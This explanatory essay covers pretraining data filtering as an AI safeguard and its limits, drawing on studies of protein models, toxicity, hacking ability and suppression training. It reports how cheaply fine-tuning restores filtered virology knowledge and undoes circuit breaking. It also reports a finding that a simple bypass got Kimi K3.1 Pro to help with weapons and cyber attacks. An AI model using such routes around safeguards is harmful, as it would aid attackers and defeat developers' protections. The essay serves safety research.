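The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins and checked every few hundred steps whether they had caught up with their unfiltered counterparts. The filtered models caught up at every size. The paper gives a price for the most expensive case, and the table uses the same rate to price the others. All the figures are for the broadest filter.

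| Parameters | Cost to match the unfiltered model at predicting viral proteins | Cost to match it at predicting the effects of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

These are averages, and some individual sets of measurements still showed a gap after fine-tuning. But the recovered model was as good a starting point for further work as the unfiltered one. When the researchers trained the recovered and unfiltered models on laboratory measurements, the two finished within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins, while the filtered model finished 0.063 behind. Fine-tuning made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that wouldn't matter to someone interested in viruses.

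Larger models learned faster per step, but not fast enough to make up for the bigger gap they had to close. They therefore needed more tokens as a share of pretraining, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that this share fell with model size for models trained on text.

The researchers think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Restoring a model with 100 billion parameters would cost roughly $1,600 to $2,600 if the cost rose in proportion to size beyond 3 billion parameters, or $50,000 to $90,000 if it rose with the square of size. The results don't show which estimate is closer, because the cost rose faster than model size between 150 million and 650 million parameters and roughly in proportion to it after that. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

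The researchers stopped pretraining after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap on viral proteins was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably have made the filter look more effective. But they tried only one kind of attack, and others may require fewer resources. Their tests measure how well a model predicts things about viral proteins, and no benchmark yet links such scores to the ability to cause harm.

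### Why biological models may be easier to restore

Restoring these models did not clearly take less computation than restoring language models. The largest one needed up to about 0.4% as many tokens as its pretraining, several times the share that EleutherAI used in its long attack on filtered language models. The main difference is that sequences in public databases are already sorted, while someone restoring a language model would have to do most of that work themselves. The labels that make viruses easy to exclude also make them easy to find, so the researchers left the cost of collecting sequences out of their estimates.

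The fine-tuning data don't have to be complete either. Wei and colleagues' results show that a model can learn about a species from its close relatives. Some ability also carries over from non-viral proteins. Training the protein study's largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone raised its average score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model, so a scientist could weaken the filter's effect without meaning to. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead.

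An attacker still needs to know how to fine-tune a model, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them. The protein researchers suggest controlling access to the models or the data in addition to filtering. They are somewhat encouraged that their models learned little about one viral family from the others. If that holds for larger models, restricting the data on a family could keep a model from learning about it, but only if those data aren't already public.

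## Can a filtered model be handed the missing knowledge, or work it out?

Fine-tuning adds missing knowledge to a model's weights, but a model can also use such knowledge without retraining. A user can paste a scientific paper into the prompt and ask questions about it, or the model may be able to deduce a missing fact from what it did learn.

### The open-book test

To test whether a filtered model can use the missing knowledge when it is handed over, EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the collection used to build its filter. It asked for questions that experts could answer unaided, and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the question in the prompt, and "open-book", with the abstract as well.

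With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models' weights without affecting their ability to use information in the prompt. But models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of chosen content, struggled to answer biology questions even when the answer was in the prompt, presumably because the scrambling affects any text on the subject, including the prompt.

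EleutherAI therefore suggests using the two methods together. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also made it more resistant to prompts containing solved example questions. But when EleutherAI fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, none of the defences worked, probably because the fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking. So in an open-weight model, circuit breaking stops people who paste text into an unmodified copy, but not people who can fine-tune it first.

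### Models that can search

An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as searching the web, and adds the results to its prompt. The model can then look up what it doesn't know, so the user doesn't have to find the text. EleutherAI acknowledges that this may make filtering less effective where harmful information is easy to find. It did not test working agents, and its models were not trained to follow instructions.

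Searching is harder than the open-book test, because EleutherAI gave the models the right abstract. An agent has to choose search terms and recognise a reliable document, and a filtered model may not know the subject's vocabulary. But it can learn some of that vocabulary from the first results and search again. It can also read far more than an abstract. A model that accepts a million tokens at once has room for about 160 papers of the average length in EleutherAI's collection.

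### Does someone who has the text need the model?

EleutherAI replies that a model with a search tool probably offers limited uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could manage without the model, because the person could use the search tool directly. The open-book test can't refute this, because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, who wouldn't need a model to answer them.

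But finding an answer in a paper is often the easy part. Someone with several virology papers might still want help understanding them, combining their methods or working out why an experiment failed. A model could add the most here, because a search engine is much less useful for these tasks.

Whether a filtered model can give that help probably depends on how much related knowledge it has. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford found that models without medical knowledge could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. However, these models had no medical text to consult.

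A stricter test gives a model examples from a field it knows nothing about. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 is not a good substitute, because it doesn't reliably stop using later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Levine and colleagues put several Python programs in their models' prompts and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models of this kind slowly get better at the task as their size increases, but they remain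 far behind models trained on the web.

Stronger models also have some trouble using what they have just read. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could work out a hidden layout, such as points along a line, from a random walk through it, and then use that layout in a new task. The best reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did not fully solve the task, though many did much better than the open-weight models. Extra guidance about the layout helped.

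A filter aimed at weapons knowledge removes much less than a filter for all of medicine or computing. It leaves most of biology and the model's general ability to plan and reason, so a capable model would have much of the background it needs to understand a paper on the missing subject. EleutherAI's reply is therefore more convincing for its own models than for the strongest models of 2026. A direct test would give three groups of people the same search engine, give one group a filtered model, another an unfiltered model and the third no model, and compare how much each group could do.

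### A restricted library for trusted users

EleutherAI suggests that a company that keeps a filtered model on its own servers could build a database of dual-use knowledge and let the model read it only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get answers based on the restricted papers, while other users would get answers from the model alone, which never learned the material.

Rathi and Radford instead suggest a separate unfiltered model for trusted users, but the company would then have to train and protect a second model. With a library, the company needs only one model and can add or remove documents without retraining it. However, the model may use those documents less skilfully than knowledge it learned in training. The company also couldn't use circuit breaking on the subject, because the model would then struggle to use the library, even for trusted users.

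The developer of an open-weight model can't run this scheme because releasing the weights means giving up control over who uses the model and how, as Tse and colleagues explain. But a research institute could download a filtered model and connect it to its own restricted papers, which would recover some of what legitimate scientists lose through filtering. Anyone else could do the same with papers that are already public.

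### Piecing together what no document states

Even without a library or a search engine, a filtered model has read a great deal of text related to the missing subject. Out-of-context reasoning is the ability to draw conclusions from training material that isn't in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional German-speaking chatbot called Pangolin. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

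A developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave hints to it in many harmless documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could combine such hints. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements about cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance puts the unnamed city somewhere on a circle around the known one, and a few more narrow it down to a single point. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

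In another test, the models had to judge how biased a coin was from individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so no small group of documents could have revealed the answer. The models trained on the more biased coin gave a higher probability to the 80% answer, though they were often wrong in absolute terms. The models did poorly on more complex problems, and Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage such reasoning where it mattered for safety.

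The city experiment was also easier than filling a gap left by a filter. The model had already learned about Paris and only had to infer that City 50337 was another name for it. It was also given about 5,000 statements on each place, all in much the same form. A filtered model would have to use hints scattered among millions of irrelevant documents to infer a fact it had never seen.

Evidence on whether larger models are better at this is mixed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which Treutlein and colleagues compared them. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o could use descriptions of fictional chatbots, learned earlier, to identify which one had produced a set of example replies, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. However, *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found that models extended a property from some members of a category to others more readily after longer pretraining,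 but less readily as model size increased when the new data stayed the same. Larger models may generalise less because they memorise the individual facts so quickly.

### What a chess model infers about check

Marosi and Antal tested whether models can work out missing knowledge, using a gap in the training data that they could define exactly. They trained small chess models only on games without any checks, then gave them positions from other games where a king had just come under attack for the first time. Among the legal replies, the models' first choice matched the move played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained normally. Their general ability to choose good moves therefore carried over almost completely.

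The models were worse at telling which replies were legal. Marosi and Antal paired positions that had the same two candidate moves, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model that ignored the board would never get both right. The smallest model got both right in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for normally trained models.

The models could learn part of the rule from games without checks, because there too a player may not move a piece if that would expose the king to attack. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal also stopped training models on positions where this restriction applies. This cut the rest of the data's contribution to the skill by 63%, while removing random groups of positions cut it by only 19% or 33%. A developer who wants to keep a model from inferring the filtered knowledge may therefore have to remove closely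 related text as well, and filtering would then hurt legitimate users more.

Other data also became less important as the models improved. Marosi and Antal compared two chess models, one trained on replies to check and one not, by the odds each gave to a legal reply over one that left the king in danger. The second model's odds fell from about 13% of the first's to about 1.5% as the models improved. This ratio equals τ/(1 + τ), where τ measures how far the rest of the data makes up for the missing training, so τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.015. The second model did learn something about check as it improved generally, but the first learned much faster.

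Sometimes a filtered model has almost nothing from which to infer the missing knowledge. In a common text notation for molecules, a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model never trained to predict these digits gave the correct one a probability of only 0.0004. The choice of digit is a convention, so knowing more about the rest of the notation doesn't reveal it.

### Could the models of 2026 do better?

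Current models can also reason in writing when they answer, using whatever facts they remember. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) found that models could reliably infer an unlearned fact in several steps if they still had the supporting facts. For example, a model that has forgotten when someone was born can work it out from the year they died and their age at death. A model trained on filtered data could likewise work out a missing conclusion if the filter had left its premises in.

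Reinventing a whole method is harder. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, made three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They then gave the models programming problems that called for the missing algorithm, and let them run code and revise failed answers. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded in any of its 128 attempts. The algorithms that were recovered tended to be simple, and some may have been remnants that the unlearning missed.

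When Zhao and colleagues added a general hint, the two better models' average success rates rose from 30% to 39% and from 35% to 41%. With a step-by-step explanation in plain language, both models reached 73% and solved every algorithm at least once. They could often carry out a method they couldn't invent. This is another reason to take supplied text seriously.

The strongest models at the end of 2026 reason far better than these three, so the failures are weak evidence about what those models could work out. Algorithms also suit reasoning, because the answer follows from things the model knows and a computer can check it immediately. But many biological facts come from experiments, and a model can't deduce from general principles exactly how a particular mutation will affect a particular virus. It could still suggest plausible possibilities for someone with a laboratory to test.

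Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether models can, in practice, develop dangerous capabilities from the harmless data that passes a filter. EleutherAI's filtered models were trained on plenty of ordinary biology and still scored at about chance on the version of the exam that shows no answer options, so they had apparently not inferred much of what was missing. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a model of similar size. When asked to write short Rust functions, the model produced code that compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. It may have inferred some Rust from other programming languages, but its training data also included the remaining 3% of the Rust text.

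Levine and colleagues found that their 1930 model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War because some later text had slipped through the filter, not because the model had predicted them. Leaks like this make inference hard to study.

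## Which harms can data filtering reach, and which can it not?

Researchers have mostly tested data filtering on knowledge of particular subjects, such as medicine or the biology of dangerous viruses. Filtering has a much weaker record against harms that depend more on how a model tends to behave than on what it knows, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. Hacking is harder to classify, because it mostly requires ordinary programming skill.

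### Facts and tendencies

A model that never learned the moves of the Sicilian Defence can't supply them, even if it doesn't refuse the request, but insulting someone doesn't require specialised knowledge of this kind. The words used in insults also appear in novels, court reports and advice about bullying, and a model that can write an argument between two characters can write abuse. The developer can't make the model unable to insult people without making it much worse at English, but can realistically aim to make insults less likely.

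Many harms involve both knowledge and propensity. To help someone build a weapon, a model has to know the answer and be willing to give it. A filter that removes weapons biology affects only the knowledge. Some developers have also tried to affect propensity by removing hateful, abusive or otherwise generally harmful text. Google DeepMind, for example, has stated the aim of reducing "unwanted or unsafe utterances" from its Gemma models.

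### Models trained on less toxic text

Researchers call text toxic if it is rude, hateful or abusive. Developers were filtering it out, often crudely, years before they worried about bioweapons. Casper and colleagues say that developers commonly block websites known for adult and toxic content, but have no standard way of doing so. For C4, a widely used collection of web text, Google removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that this filter removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

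Better classifiers reduce that problem, but a model trained on clean text may still not behave better. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. Models trained after toxicity filtering wrote less toxic text, but they were also worse at recognising toxic text. Removing the least toxic documents instead made models better at recognising it. A company that wants its model to moderate a forum or notice abusive users would therefore lose some of that ability by filtering.

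Recognising toxicity may also help a model avoid it. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues trained small language models on mixtures of clean web text and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Before steering, adding 4chan posts made the models write more toxic text. The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activity as they wrote. This worked better on models trained on some 4chan posts, which could end up less toxic than models trained only on clean text, with less damage to their general ability. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on plenty of toxic examples represents toxicity as a distinct feature, which is easier to suppress without affecting anything else.

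This result is less useful to developers of open-weight models because the steering is applied while the model is running. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the steering, and without it the model writes more toxic text than one trained on clean data.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, and combining it with filtering also had mixed effects. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text from which they had removed toxic and other harmful material, and then gave them safety training. According to EleutherAI's summary of this study and the 4chan one, models that had both filtering and safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain kinds of prompts than models that had safety training alone. Both teams suspected that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

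### Why facts might be different

In EleutherAI's experiment, filtering out weapons biology left models knowing less of the proxy biology and made them much harder to retrain than models with post-training safeguards. If understanding harmful material made models safer in general, this filtering should have backfired. EleutherAI therefore suggests limiting the idea to propensities, which a model can display without precise knowledge. Scientific and engineering facts are precise, and a model learns each one from a small part of its training data, so removing that part can leave it without the fact.

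Propensities, by contrast, may come from material spread across the whole corpus. Rudeness and obedience appear in so many kinds of text that no practical filter would remove every example. This is plausible, but EleutherAI's own argument is based on the precision of knowledge, and EleutherAI presents the whole explanation as speculation.

EleutherAI did run one test on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. Both had learned to follow instructions. EleutherAI attacked them with several kinds of prompts, interference with their internal activity, and more than a thousand steps of fine-tuning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then graded their replies to 250 harmful requests on whether the models tried to comply and whether they succeeded. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it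 was substantially more vulnerable when the prompt included examples of harmful compliance.

Circuit breaking worked well on these models, although it had failed quickly under fine-tuning in the biology experiments. Another defence, teaching the models to comply with harmful requests but give useless answers, was largely ineffective.

These results fit EleutherAI's explanation but are only weak evidence for it. They come from two small models, and EleutherAI warns against assuming that they hold for large ones. The biology and toxicity experiments also used different model sizes, filters and attacks, and nobody checked whether the toxicity filter had caught as large a share of its target as the biology filter had. A filter that missed too much would produce the same poor result whether it targeted a propensity or a fact. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to filter a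 set of facts and a propensity out of the same corpus equally thoroughly and attack both models in the same way.

Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence slightly differently. They think filtering out an entire field of science or engineering gives more lasting protection than filtering for simple propensities or niche scientific topics. Their example of a niche topic is the virus data that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out, an omission that a short run of fine-tuning partly made up for. But on EleutherAI's account, filtering should work well for niche topics, because knowledge of them comes from few documents.

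The two accounts are compatible if removing something and keeping it out are different problems. A fact or propensity is harder to remove the more widely it is spread through the corpus, and harder to restore the more the model would have to learn to regain it. A niche topic can be easy both to remove and to restore, because there is little of it. A broad field takes more work to remove, but restoring it also takes a lot of text. A propensity is the worst case. It is hard to remove because it is spread widely, and a few examples may be enough to restore it because the model already has the language and general knowledge it needs and only has to learn how to apply them.

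### Can a filtered model still learn to refuse?

The toxicity experiments suggest that it could be hard to train a filtered model to refuse requests about a subject that rarely appeared in its training data, because the model might not recognise the subject.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, however, this depended on the kind of filter. Refusal training worked better on a model whose training data had medical tokens removed than on an unfiltered model, but it generalised poorly when whole documents had been removed. A model that could read medical tokens as context, but wasn't trained to predict them, came close to the unfiltered model, refusing slightly fewer health questions and still answering ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training three times and saw a similar pattern when they taught the models to refuse with a single special token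 instead of a sentence.

Rathi and Radford think this is consistent with the toxicity results. A token-filtered model can learn to refuse whenever a question contains unfamiliar words, but that doesn't work for toxic text. Polite text contains nearly all the words in an abusive sentence, so a model trained on polite text has to recognise abuse from how the words are combined.

The same reasoning may explain why document filtering did worse. Removing whole documents leaves medical words scattered through the remaining documents, so the model sees many of them, but not often enough to learn what they have in common. This would matter in practice because EleutherAI and Anthropic both removed whole documents. But Rathi and Radford's largest models had only 1.8 billion parameters, and a larger model might learn enough from the scattered words to recognise the subject.

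Refusals on top of filtering are mainly a service to honest users, since anyone with the weights can train them away again.

### Adding text instead of removing it

If harmful text teaches a model something useful about harm, a developer might do better to keep the text and change what the model learns from it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using automatic scores to tag each passage of training text as good or bad. The model learned to write both kinds, and when the researchers prompted it with the good tag, it produced up to ten times less undesirable text than an ordinary model. This worked better than filtering, which also removed whatever else the model could have learned from the bad text. The method has a flaw for open-weight models, however, because the model can still produce bad text when prompted with the other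 tag.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues filtered and tagged the training data, used a language model to rewrite harmful passages so that they explained the danger, and added conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests and says why. Attacks on the resulting model succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained in the usual way. Filtering alone had mixed results, so much of the improvement must have come from the added and rewritten text.

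In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower question of whether writing about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves. Web text contains a lot of such writing, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. A language model trained to act as an AI assistant might treat this text as a description of how it should behave. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the same size as EleutherAI's, on different amounts of it, then gave them scenarios in which an AI could behave well or badly and recorded which option they chose.

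Adding artificial documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose the bad option more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect in the other direction, cutting the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank but did not disappear after post-training, in which the developer trains all the models to be helpful and harmless. So pretraining text can still affect a model's behaviour even after a developer has trained that behaviour directly.

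Ordinary post-training is a much easier test to survive than an attack, because it pushes a model towards good behaviour, as the added documents do. Someone with the weights can push the model the other way, and EleutherAI's test on the *Safety Pretraining* models gives little reason to expect a good propensity to survive that. A multiple-choice answer about a hypothetical scenario is also only a rough guide to how a model behaves during a long task with real tools.

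Adding text to the training data could still do some good in an open-weight model. Most people who download one don't set out to make it worse, but a firm that fine-tunes it on contracts might weaken its refusals by accident. Good behaviour may survive such accidents better if the model learns it in pretraining as well as post-training, though this would need separate testing. Filtering out dangerous knowledge is more promising against someone who wants a malicious assistant.

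### Hacking and ordinary programming

A model's ability to hack depends on some specialised knowledge, but mostly on being able to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does in unusual circumstances, and try things until something works. Programmers need the same abilities to fix bugs. Removing text about attacks from the training data therefore leaves most of these abilities in place, and removing enough programming text to affect them would also leave the model without useful coding skills.

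A model's specialised knowledge also matters less if the user can supply it. A description of a newly found security flaw will not be in any existing model's training data, filtered or not, but an attacker can paste it into the prompt. The model's usefulness to the attacker then depends more on its skill than on the facts it memorised in training.

The Chinese developer Moonshot has published the clearest measurement of what filtering does here. On 23 October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. According to Maier's summary of the announcement, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the model's general training text and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the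 part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

Moonshot removed the security material from both places and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want a model that anyone can download to be better at hacking than every existing one.

### Which stage did Moonshot filter?

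Maier places the filtering in mid-training, a stage after the main part of pretraining in which developers train the model on richer and more specialised text. (EleutherAI calls its version annealing.) AsiaOne describes the removed text only as part of "the training corpus", which could suggest that Moonshot filtered the model's pretraining data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* confirms that the new model is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company released in July.

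Moonshot's filtering therefore limited only what later training added, while EleutherAI filtered out the target material from the start. Rathi and Radford had found filtering far less effective when it started partway through training.

To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot also trained a version without it. Both versions were tested on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the software's usual protections switched on. Constantin gives the scores for both versions and for a competing open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

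| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved well over twice as many as Kimi K3. Its score was 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3's, and would have been 57.2 points higher without the removal. About five-sixths of that 57.2-point gain therefore came from training that Moonshot considered safe to keep, or from security material that it failed to find.

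This result would be expected if hacking is mostly general skill. The test also depended more on skill than on knowledge, because the flaws were recent and the model received the code and a hint. Filtering might have made more difference on a test that relied more on remembered techniques. A developer that filtered from the start of pretraining could probably lower the score further, though general coding practice would still improve the model's ability to work out an attack on its own.

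Without the removal, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have done better on this test than DeepSeek's model, which people could already download. The 9.5-point difference was enough to make it slightly worse, so by that standard the removal did what Moonshot wanted. According to Maier, Moonshot also said that its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

That comparison leaves out monitoring and blocking, which only a closed model's developer can do. An attacker who fears being noticed would therefore find an open-weight model more useful than a closed model with the same score.

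Moonshot argues that open weights also help defenders, for instance by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. The same removal presumably makes the model worse at this too, since a defender has to recognise a program's flaws just as an attacker does. Moonshot tested only attacks, so its results don't show how much defenders would lose.

### After the weights came out

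Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Within a week, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the safety research organisation FAR.AI had published a test of the model's refusals, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. With a simple bypass that required no retraining, it gave harmful help in every area they tested, on up to 99.4% of requests.

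Their test measured the model's willingness to help, so it doesn't contradict Moonshot's figures on its ability. But it means that refusals add almost nothing to the protection from filtering. A determined attacker is limited only by what the model can't do, which on Moonshot's test is 19% of the tasks.

Whether fine-tuning could restore the missing ability is a separate question. Moonshot's stated reasons concern how its model compares with others, and Maier's summary doesn't include any attempt to retrain the model on the removed material. The version trained without the removal suggests that an attacker could gain roughly 9.5 points on this test by putting that material back. Assembling it would take more effort than collecting documents, because reinforcement learning needs working practice tasks and a way to check the results. Training a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters also takes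 far more computing than EleutherAI's $50 experiment. Few attackers would find this worthwhile when the released model already solves four tasks out of five.

In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards, found the previous model, Kimi K3, significantly less capable at hacking than the best models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The institutes used their own tests, so these percentages are not comparable with Moonshot's. They are also a poor guide to Kimi K3's successor, which solves 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, whereas Kimi K3 solved only a third.

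### Nudity in image generators

Something similar happened with image generators several years earlier. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from text, first appeared in 2022 with a separate program that blanked out explicit results, but users could switch it off. For version 2, released that November, the company Stability AI instead filtered the training data, using a classifier to remove images that were likely to be explicit.

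The filter worked well enough that users noticed, and many complained. It had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users found the new version worse at drawing them. Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter, which still removed most adult content but fewer harmless pictures. EleutherAI's biology filter made the same kind of mistake when it removed an article about a basketball tournament, but the image filter's damage was immediately visible in badly drawn figures.

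Some users then got around the limit by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of images Stability AI had removed, and they shared the results. Others kept using version 1.5, which had come out a month before version 2 and had no comparable filter on its training data. Stability AI could not withdraw it from the people who already had it.

The ability to generate nudity is like a propensity in that fine-tuning has to add comparatively little to restore it. A filtered image generator still learns about faces, poses, skin and light from millions of other pictures. Restoring a body of knowledge like virology would mean supplying thousands of separate facts, most of which the model can't work out from what it already knows.

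Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The finding covers modified generators in general, so it doesn't show how many started from a model with filtered training data. Offenders didn't need to start from a filtered model, because an unfiltered version was in circulation.

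## Can training be designed so that the knowledge is harder to restore?

Filtering leaves a gap in a model's knowledge but does nothing else to stop someone from filling it. Rosati and colleagues argue that the time this takes also depends on how readily the model's weights respond to new training. Several research groups have tried methods that go beyond filtering. The results so far are promising in small models, but only one method has made the knowledge much harder to restore than filtering alone does.

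### Training against the removed text

Developers normally don't use the text they filter out of a corpus, but Glarou and Jaggi used it to teach the model what not to learn. They trained on the same filtered text as in their plain-filtering baseline, but after every 50 ordinary updates they made one that pushed the model away from a batch of removed documents. For these updates they used only the most medical 5% of the original corpus, because training against harmless documents that the classifier had mislabelled would damage useful knowledge.

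In simplified form, the two kinds of update are:

ordinary update: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ; kept text)

suppression update: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(θ; removed text)

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the size of the update and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An ordinary update moves the weights against the gradient, which makes the kept text more probable. A suppression update moves them along the gradient, which makes the removed text less probable. The constant c, which makes suppression updates larger, was 5 for most of the models and 3 for the largest.

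Suppression works much better during pretraining than afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi also applied the same kind of update, using the same documents, to a finished model with 521 million parameters. Restoring the medical knowledge then took only 6% more fine-tuning than after filtering alone. With suppression during pretraining, it took 13.5 times as much as after filtering alone, possibly because the ordinary updates between suppression updates keep rebuilding useful knowledge, so the model can undergo many suppression updates without general damage.

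The results also depended on the setup of the optimiser, the program that calculates each update partly from a record of earlier ones. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for the two kinds of update. With a shared record, the models seemed to know far less about medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the difference disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. The shared record also did much more damage to their knowledge of biology.

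### Twenty times a small number

At 1.03 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million, about a twentieth as many. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 4 times at 224 million and 14 times at 521 million.

Suppression increased training computation by only about 2%, but it increased memory use by roughly a third to a half. On general text, the largest suppressed model's loss was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, while filtering alone lowered the loss by 0.02. The damage was greater in biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. Loss on the correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59 with suppression, 0.44 with filtering alone, and 1.01 with the removal of individual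 medical tokens.

But 2.09 million tokens is still very little. It is about 0.01% of what the model read in pretraining, or about 340 average-length papers from EleutherAI's collection. One high-end chip could process it in less than a minute. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts are small in absolute terms.

The advantage also depends on the test. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their largest models on up to 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but by the end it did about as well as the token-filtered one. So suppression may add less to a good token filter than the 20-fold figure suggests. Glarou and Jaggi propose combining the two but have not yet tested this.

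### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Filtering and suppression both depend on finding the dangerous documents, and some always slip through. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a way to handle documents that nobody has labelled. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject, steers what the model learns about the subject into that part, and deletes that part after training.

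*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces an improved version. Suppose a developer wants to use it to remove a model's knowledge of chess. The developer first sorts the corpus into text that is clearly about chess, text that clearly isn't, and unclear cases. When the model trains on chess text, it predicts the text as usual, but training changes only the reserved weights. When it trains on text that clearly isn't about chess, the developer temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the model learns to do without them. On unclear cases, training can change any weight. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

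Some of the unlabelled text will contain chess, which could teach chess to the rest of the network. But once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in chess, the network relies heavily on them to predict it, so unlabelled chess text changes them more than the other weights. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues found evidence of it in a trained model by measuring which weights each text would change if there were no restrictions on which weights it could update.

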